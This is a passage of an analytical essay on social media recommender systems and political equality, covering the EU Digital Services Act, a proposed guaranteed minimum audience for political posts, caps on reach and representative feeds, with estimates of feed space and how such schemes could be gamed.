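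The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to get better data. Its strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these platforms must assess whether their services, including their recommender systems, create systemic risks, such as negative effects on civic discourse and elections. They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. They must also offer at least one version of the feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user, which helps to preserve a baseline similar to a newest-first feed.

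Article 40 of the Act lets qualified researchers use data that is already public, such as posts and view counts. Since 29 October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also apply for internal data if they need it to study systemic risks in the EU. In principle, a team could request the number of impressions each author received and repeat Lazovich and colleagues' analysis. But a platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, and the rules wouldn't entitle anyone to data for a study of purely American politics.

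The European Commission has begun to enforce these duties. In October 2025 it announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to access public data. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access and partly for its paid verification badges and its register of adverts. In January 2026 it widened an existing investigation of X's recommender system to include the move to ranking by Grok.

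The fine concerned transparency and the design of the badges, not how X divides attention among speakers. The Act doesn't define civic discourse or specify how much concentration would harm it. If a vetted researcher found that 1% of authors got 80% of the impressions, regulators would have evidence they have so far lacked, but the Commission would still need to argue that this concentration made speakers or readers worse off.

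## Guaranteeing every speaker a minimum audience

Brown, a philosopher at the University of Ottawa, argues that the concentration of attention on platforms undermines political equality. Brown wants platforms to guarantee each speaker a minimum number of impressions for political posts.

### From equal votes to reach

The argument starts from Niko Kolodny's *Rule Over None II* (2014), which holds that citizens are social equals only if they have equal opportunities to influence political decisions. This influence can be formal, such as a vote, or informal. Informal influence depends on resources such as money and free time, which people use to inform themselves or persuade other voters. Kolodny thinks inequalities in formal and informal influence are equally threatening to social equality. For example, two citizens with equal votes are not social equals if one of them can always get his way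 through lobbying and campaign spending.

Brown then adds reach to the list of resources, since people can't be persuaded by a post they never see. The claim covers only political speech. A small circle of supporters may be enough for a person's self-respect, but political speakers compete. A thousand readers help a tenants' group more if the landlords have five hundred readers than if they have five million.

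Finally, Brown argues that platforms distribute reach unfairly. Besides the concentration of followers and retweets on Twitter, Brown points to owners who promote their own posts, subscriptions that move a user's replies up, and differences in spare time and digital skill. This also matters for people who never post. Brown thinks they should still have the chance to be heard, just as people who rarely vote should have their votes count as much as anyone else's.

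Philosophers dispute the starting point. *Democracy and Social Equality* argues that political inequalities are at best contingently related to social inequality. If so, two people could be social equals even if one reaches a far larger audience. Brown can fall back on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that a majority decision is unfair unless everyone has had a fair opportunity to express their views. Dworkin's view supports a decent minimum rather than equality, which is enough for Brown's proposal because it would provide only a minimum.

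### Deserved and undeserved obscurity

Brown and Lazar share a Rawlsian principle which, applied to platforms, means that two people with the same talent and the same ambition to share their political views should be equally likely to win an audience's attention. Brown counts speakers as talented if prospective audiences want to give them attention.

Brown concedes that platforms can't apply this test. They don't know whether someone posts rarely because of a second job or a lack of interest, and finding out would invade people's privacy. They also can't easily tell whether people would want to read a speaker they have never seen.

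Brown responds with a principle of charity. Where there are serious reasons to think that unfair inequalities affect reach, platforms should not assume that little-heard speakers deserve their obscurity. Applying this principle will sometimes promote people audiences had good reason to ignore, but Brown considers that a smaller wrong than continuing to bury people audiences would have wanted to hear.

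Which error is worse also depends on how common each one is and how much harm it does. Suppose only ten of every hundred obscure speakers would find an audience if promoted. The platform would have to promote all hundred to help those ten. That may be worthwhile if it takes readers a few seconds a day, but not if it fills a third of their feed. The principle therefore supports some guarantee but doesn't determine its size.

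### The recommendation floor

Brown calls the guarantee a recommendation floor and illustrates it with an imaginary platform where the median user's political posts get fewer than 500 impressions a week in total. The platform would guarantee each verified account at least 500 impressions on each of up to ten political posts a week, for a guaranteed total of up to 5,000. Verification would ensure that each account belongs to a person and that nobody has more than one. The platform would choose who sees each post by interest and location, so a post in Japanese calling for bike lanes in Tokyo would go to people there who follow local politics or cycling. After those 500 impressions, the usual ranking would determine whether the post got more. Posts that break the platform's rules would get no guarantee.

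In a ranking system, a minimum audience would be a constraint across all feeds, because each would have to leave room for posts that the others hadn't yet shown often enough.

The limit of ten posts is meant to stop people from flooding the system. But because Brown's figures apply to each post, someone who writes ten posts gets ten times the guarantee of someone who writes one. This favours people with more spare time, which is one of the advantages Brown wants to neutralise. A platform could avoid this by guaranteeing each person a total weekly audience, which they could use on one post or divide among several.

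### Room in the feed

Brown considers floors feasible because platforms already count impressions, sort posts by topic and target them by interest. The software may indeed be simple, but every guaranteed impression has to appear in somebody's feed. If a platform has *N* active accounts and a share *p* of them use the full floor, the average number of guaranteed posts each account sees in a week is

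$$\frac{5{,}000 \times pN}{N} = 5{,}000\,p$$

When *p* is 5%, that makes 250 posts a week. For comparison, the median participant in Piccardi and colleagues' re-ranking experiment saw 94 posts a day on X, or 658 a week. The table shows how much of a feed that size the guaranteed posts would fill under Brown's floor and under a hypothetical floor of 100 impressions per post for up to five posts.

| Accounts using the full floor | Brown's floor: posts per week | Share of feed | Smaller floor: posts per week | Share of feed |
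|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 8% | 5 | 1% |
| 5% | 250 | 38% | 25 | 4% |
| 10% | 500 | 76% | 50 | 8% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 152% | 100 | 15% |

These shares are somewhat too high because the experiment counted only posts seen in desktop browsers, and some speakers already get part of their floor from ordinary recommendations. But targeting would make the burden uneven. If the platform sent political posts only to the third of users who are interested in politics, each of those users would get 750 of these posts a week when *p* is 5%, which is more than the median feed contains. Also, a post about a town's library can't reach 500 local readers if the town has only 400 users, so the platform would have to show the post to some people twice or show it to people outside the town.

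Computer scientists have studied the same limit in online marketplaces. In *FairRec* (2020), a platform shows *k* items to each of *m* customers and guarantees exposure to *n* producers, so the guarantee can't exceed *mk*/*n*. If every account on a social network reads 658 posts a week and claims the guaranteed minimum, the guarantee can't exceed 658 impressions a week, and a guarantee that high would fill every feed. In the marketplaces studied, raising the guarantee towards the maximum made exposure more equal and reduced it for popular producers. It also made the recommendations less useful to customers, though *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (2022) found this loss was small.

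Brown's numbers are illustrative, and a platform could choose lower ones, but a small floor would barely change the distribution of attention. On Twitter in 2021, the top 1% of authors received almost 80% of impressions. If guaranteed posts displaced other posts in proportion to their impressions, a floor that filled 38% of the feed would cut that share to about 50%. A floor that filled 4% would cut it to about 77%.

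A platform could also protect readers by reserving a fixed part of the feed, say 5%, and dividing it equally among the speakers who claim it. Each speaker's guaranteed audience would then shrink as more people claimed a share. With 658 posts per feed each week, each claimant would get about 658 impressions a week if 5% of accounts took part, but about 165 if 20% did.

### What an impression gives the speaker

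An impression is only a display, so a speaker could receive all 5,000 without anyone reading a word. If one viewer in a hundred stops to read, a guaranteed post gets five readers. Brown's case for reach begins with uptake, which means that listeners understand what a speaker is saying and what the speaker means by it, and the floor doesn't guarantee that.

Brown opens with a street preacher whom everyone hurries past, and says she has at least been heard. That is plausible if the aim is to treat her as an equal, because she got the same chance as anyone else on that street, but much less plausible if the aim is influence over political decisions. A platform could guarantee readers instead of impressions, but it would then need more impressions for posts that fewer people wanted to read. If one in a hundred viewers read a post, guaranteeing it 500 readers would take 50,000 impressions.

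The guaranteed impressions may be more useful as a trial, although Brown doesn't present them that way. Suppose 2% of viewers respond to a typical post. About ten out of 500 viewers would respond, but chance could easily make the number anything from four to sixteen. One post would be enough to identify a speaker who draws responses from 6% of viewers, but not one who draws them from 3%. Ten posts would distinguish the 3% speaker from the typical one, with about 150 responses against 100. The platform would then have some evidence about the talent that Brown says it can't observe in advance, and would need the principle of charity only until it had that evidence. The platform would do better to ask a sample of viewers whether they were glad to have seen the post than to count likes and replies, because counting those would reward provocation.

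### Ceilings on reach

A platform could also limit the largest audiences. Brown describes recommendation ceilings but doesn't defend them in detail. These would cap recommended impressions for political content, much as campaign finance laws cap spending.

The legal scholar Erin Miller makes the main argument for ceilings on audience size in *Amplified Speech* (2021). She argues that people need others to challenge their ideas so they can form their own views, and need some recognition to respect themselves. For these purposes, 500,000 listeners are not 5,000 times as good as 100, partly because nobody can take in thousands of replies. People also have an interest in taking part in politics, which may require a larger audience. But every citizen shares that interest, so it supports at most an equal claim to be heard, and "we cannot all be heard by millions."

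Miller concludes that a right to a very large audience must rest mainly on the benefits to listeners. Democratic debate needs a range of views, direct clashes between them, and what Miller calls mobility, a way for ideas to move from the fringe to the mainstream. Mass audiences can help by giving citizens shared facts to discuss, but they can also crowd out other speakers.

This answers a famous speaker's complaint about being capped, but it doesn't show that a cap would be good for everyone else. Brown gives two cases where a cap could do harm. A video of police brutality may need to go viral before anyone acts on it, and voters need to see what their elected leaders say to hold them to account. A platform that made exceptions for such posts would have to judge which posts matter to the public. A cap on recommendations would also do little to reduce the audience of a speaker who already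 has ten million followers.

Even so, Brown's own premises seem to favour ceilings over floors. If influence depends on how one's audience compares with an opponent's, raising a tenant from 500 impressions to 5,000 achieves little against a landlords' association with five million, which would still have a thousand times as many. A cap of 500,000 impressions would reduce that to a hundred times as many.

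The evidence on ceilings is indirect. In Larooij and Törnberg's simulation, making heavily reposted content less visible cut the highest repost count from 243 to 121. The nearest field test is a Bluesky experiment, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026). Its 2,000 American participants each used one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed demoted toxic posts, promoted constructive ones, and lowered the ranking of "super posters", people who posted more than five times in 24 hours. The super-poster penalty reset each day.

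According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), people with this feed saw less toxic content than people with an engagement-based feed, and after the election they enjoyed Bluesky more. So limiting the most active users needn't spoil a platform for everyone else. But the experiment can't separate the effect of that limit from the effects of the other two changes. It also restricted how often people posted rather than how many people they reached, so someone who posted once a day to a million readers would not have been penalized.

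Caps could also affect what people write. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) models users who may post a more popular opinion than the one they hold. When an algorithm matches posts with like-minded viewers, a tight cap on visibility gives users less reason to misrepresent their views when polarisation is high, but the incentive returns when the cap is loose. In the model, greater sincerity comes from showing posts to people who already agree, which conflicts with the diversity condition.

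Cheng and colleagues suggest letting users limit how far each of their posts can spread. Some people keep quiet because a remark meant for a few friends can spread worldwide. A voluntary limit could bring them into the discussion without anyone having to judge which posts matter, though it wouldn't restrain speakers who want a mass audience.

### Boosting groups or matching opinions

Floors treat every speaker alike, but some people get less attention because of prejudice. Brown cites a study of health researchers on Twitter, in which women were as active as men but had fewer followers, likes and retweets on average. A platform could raise the ranking of political posts by members of groups that face such prejudice, which Brown calls "affirmative amplification". It would have to know users' gender, race or income. People could lie about these to gain reach, checking their answers would invade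 their privacy, and treating groups differently might be illegal in some countries. Brown prefers floors for these reasons.

Population-representative feeds, another proposal from Cheng and colleagues, show each opinion in proportion to the share of users who hold it. If 10% of users strongly oppose a rent cap but write half the posts about it, their view would get 10% of the impressions on the subject instead of about half. This balance could apply to every feed or only to the platform's total impressions. In the second version, landlords could still see mostly posts against the cap. Users could also choose how far to rebalance their own feeds.

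Such feeds would correct the false picture of public opinion that very active posters create. To build one, a platform would have to place posts and users on a map of political views. For users who never post, it would have to infer their views or ask about them. It would also have to choose which population the feed should represent, since a platform's users may differ from the country's citizens. Bluesky's users, for example, lean left.

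Matching each view's share of impressions to its share of users doesn't give speakers equal chances, because the platform could meet its target by showing one celebrity for each view. It also holds back new ideas. If 1% of users want to abolish private renting, their view gets 1% of the impressions, even though it may have little support because few people have heard the case for it. This conflicts with Miller's condition of mobility, whereas a guaranteed minimum audience is the same for unpopular and popular views.

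| Reform | What the platform controls | What it would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | Minimum impressions for each speaker | Which accounts belong to different people, and which posts are political |
| Ceiling | Maximum recommended impressions | Which posts are political, and which of them the public needs to see in large numbers |
| Group boost | Extra ranking weight for some speakers | Who belongs to each group, and how much of its gap in reach is unfair |
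| Representative feed | Each opinion's share of impressions | What every post expresses, and what all users think, including silent ones |

### Owners, listeners and costs

Platforms are private property, and two philosophers both named Andrew Cohen compare them to shopping malls, whose owners may decide which political messages to allow. Brown replies that the function of a place limits its owner's rights. People may choose whom to admit to their living rooms, but a café owner may not turn customers away because of their race, since cafés are public gathering places. The Cohens think this kind of argument fails if speakers can go elsewhere. Brown argues that a blog nobody visits can't substitute for a large platform, just as an empty park can't substitute for the busiest square in town.

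The café example supports a right to enter, but a café owner doesn't have to make the other customers listen. Brown's better argument, borrowed from Lazar, is that platforms already decide where attention goes and so share responsibility for the result. A law requiring floors would also face an obstacle in the United States, because, as Miller notes, the Supreme Court has firmly rejected appeals to equality among speakers in free speech cases. Such a law would have a better chance if its defenders emphasised what listeners gain from hearing more ideas, a benefit Brown also claims for floors.

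Readers may object that they didn't ask for these posts. Brown answers that they could still follow, block and scroll past whomever they liked, and that they already have little control over recommendations. This is a fair answer if guaranteed posts replace only other recommendations. But if half of a 658-post feed comes from accounts the reader follows, 250 guaranteed posts would take up 76% of the rest. Putting guaranteed posts in a separate tab would respect readers' choices completely, but the platform couldn't guarantee that anyone would see them.

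The final objection is that floors would cost influencers and platforms money. Brown replies that democratic aims can justify limits on business, just as public health justifies warnings on cigarette packets. The comparison shows that a cost doesn't rule out a regulation, but regulators have good evidence that cigarettes do harm, while nobody has yet measured the benefit of a floor. Brown asks researchers with access to platform data to run simulations. The closest real test is the news ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which inserted posts from reliable outlets, yet its users reported worse experiences.

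### Political labels and AI-written posts

A floor for political posts requires a definition of "political". Brown points out that platforms already use one. In February 2024 Meta said it would not proactively recommend political content on Instagram and Threads, a category that included posts about governments, elections and social topics. People have a reason to avoid a label that stops their posts from being recommended, but they would have a reason to seek one that guaranteed 500 impressions. Brown suggests that users could flag their own posts as political, but a bakery could then get the guaranteed impressions for pictures of its bread by adding a line about business taxes.

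Automatic labels have the opposite problem, because they miss some political speech. Brady and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to find posts about politics or major social issues. In one post, a user lamented NASA's decision to close a space telescope and hoped someone would reverse it. The model classed the post as non-political, although it concerned a government agency's decision. A tenant who writes that the ceiling is leaking again, without mentioning housing policy, could lose the guarantee in the same way.

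AI tools make the floor easier to exploit. Verification can establish that an account belongs to a person, but not that the person wrote the posts. The effort of writing discourages people from reaching the limit of ten posts, but a language model can produce ten passable posts in seconds. More people would then use the whole floor, and if about 13% of accounts did, guaranteed posts would fill the entire median feed. A campaign with 1,000 supporters willing to post its script could claim five million impressions a week with only one account per person.

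Supporters might also sell their share. Miller says advertising on Facebook costs about a dollar per click. If one impression in a hundred led to a click, a full floor would be worth about $50 a week to an advertiser, and many people would rent out their accounts for less.

Even a modest incentive attracts false accounts. The Bluesky researchers found many illegitimate sign-ups for their study, including people who applied with several email addresses. They removed sign-ups with duplicate IP addresses and required some past activity, a network of followers, and a profile picture or biography. Cheng and colleagues discuss similar defences against AI-driven bots, such as giving new or little-trusted accounts less influence, and warn that these can wrongly penalise new users. A platform that used such checks to protect its minimum-audience guarantee would exclude many newcomers with no followers,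 who need the guarantee most. Checking identity documents would let them in, but would reduce the privacy of people who have good reason to post under another name.
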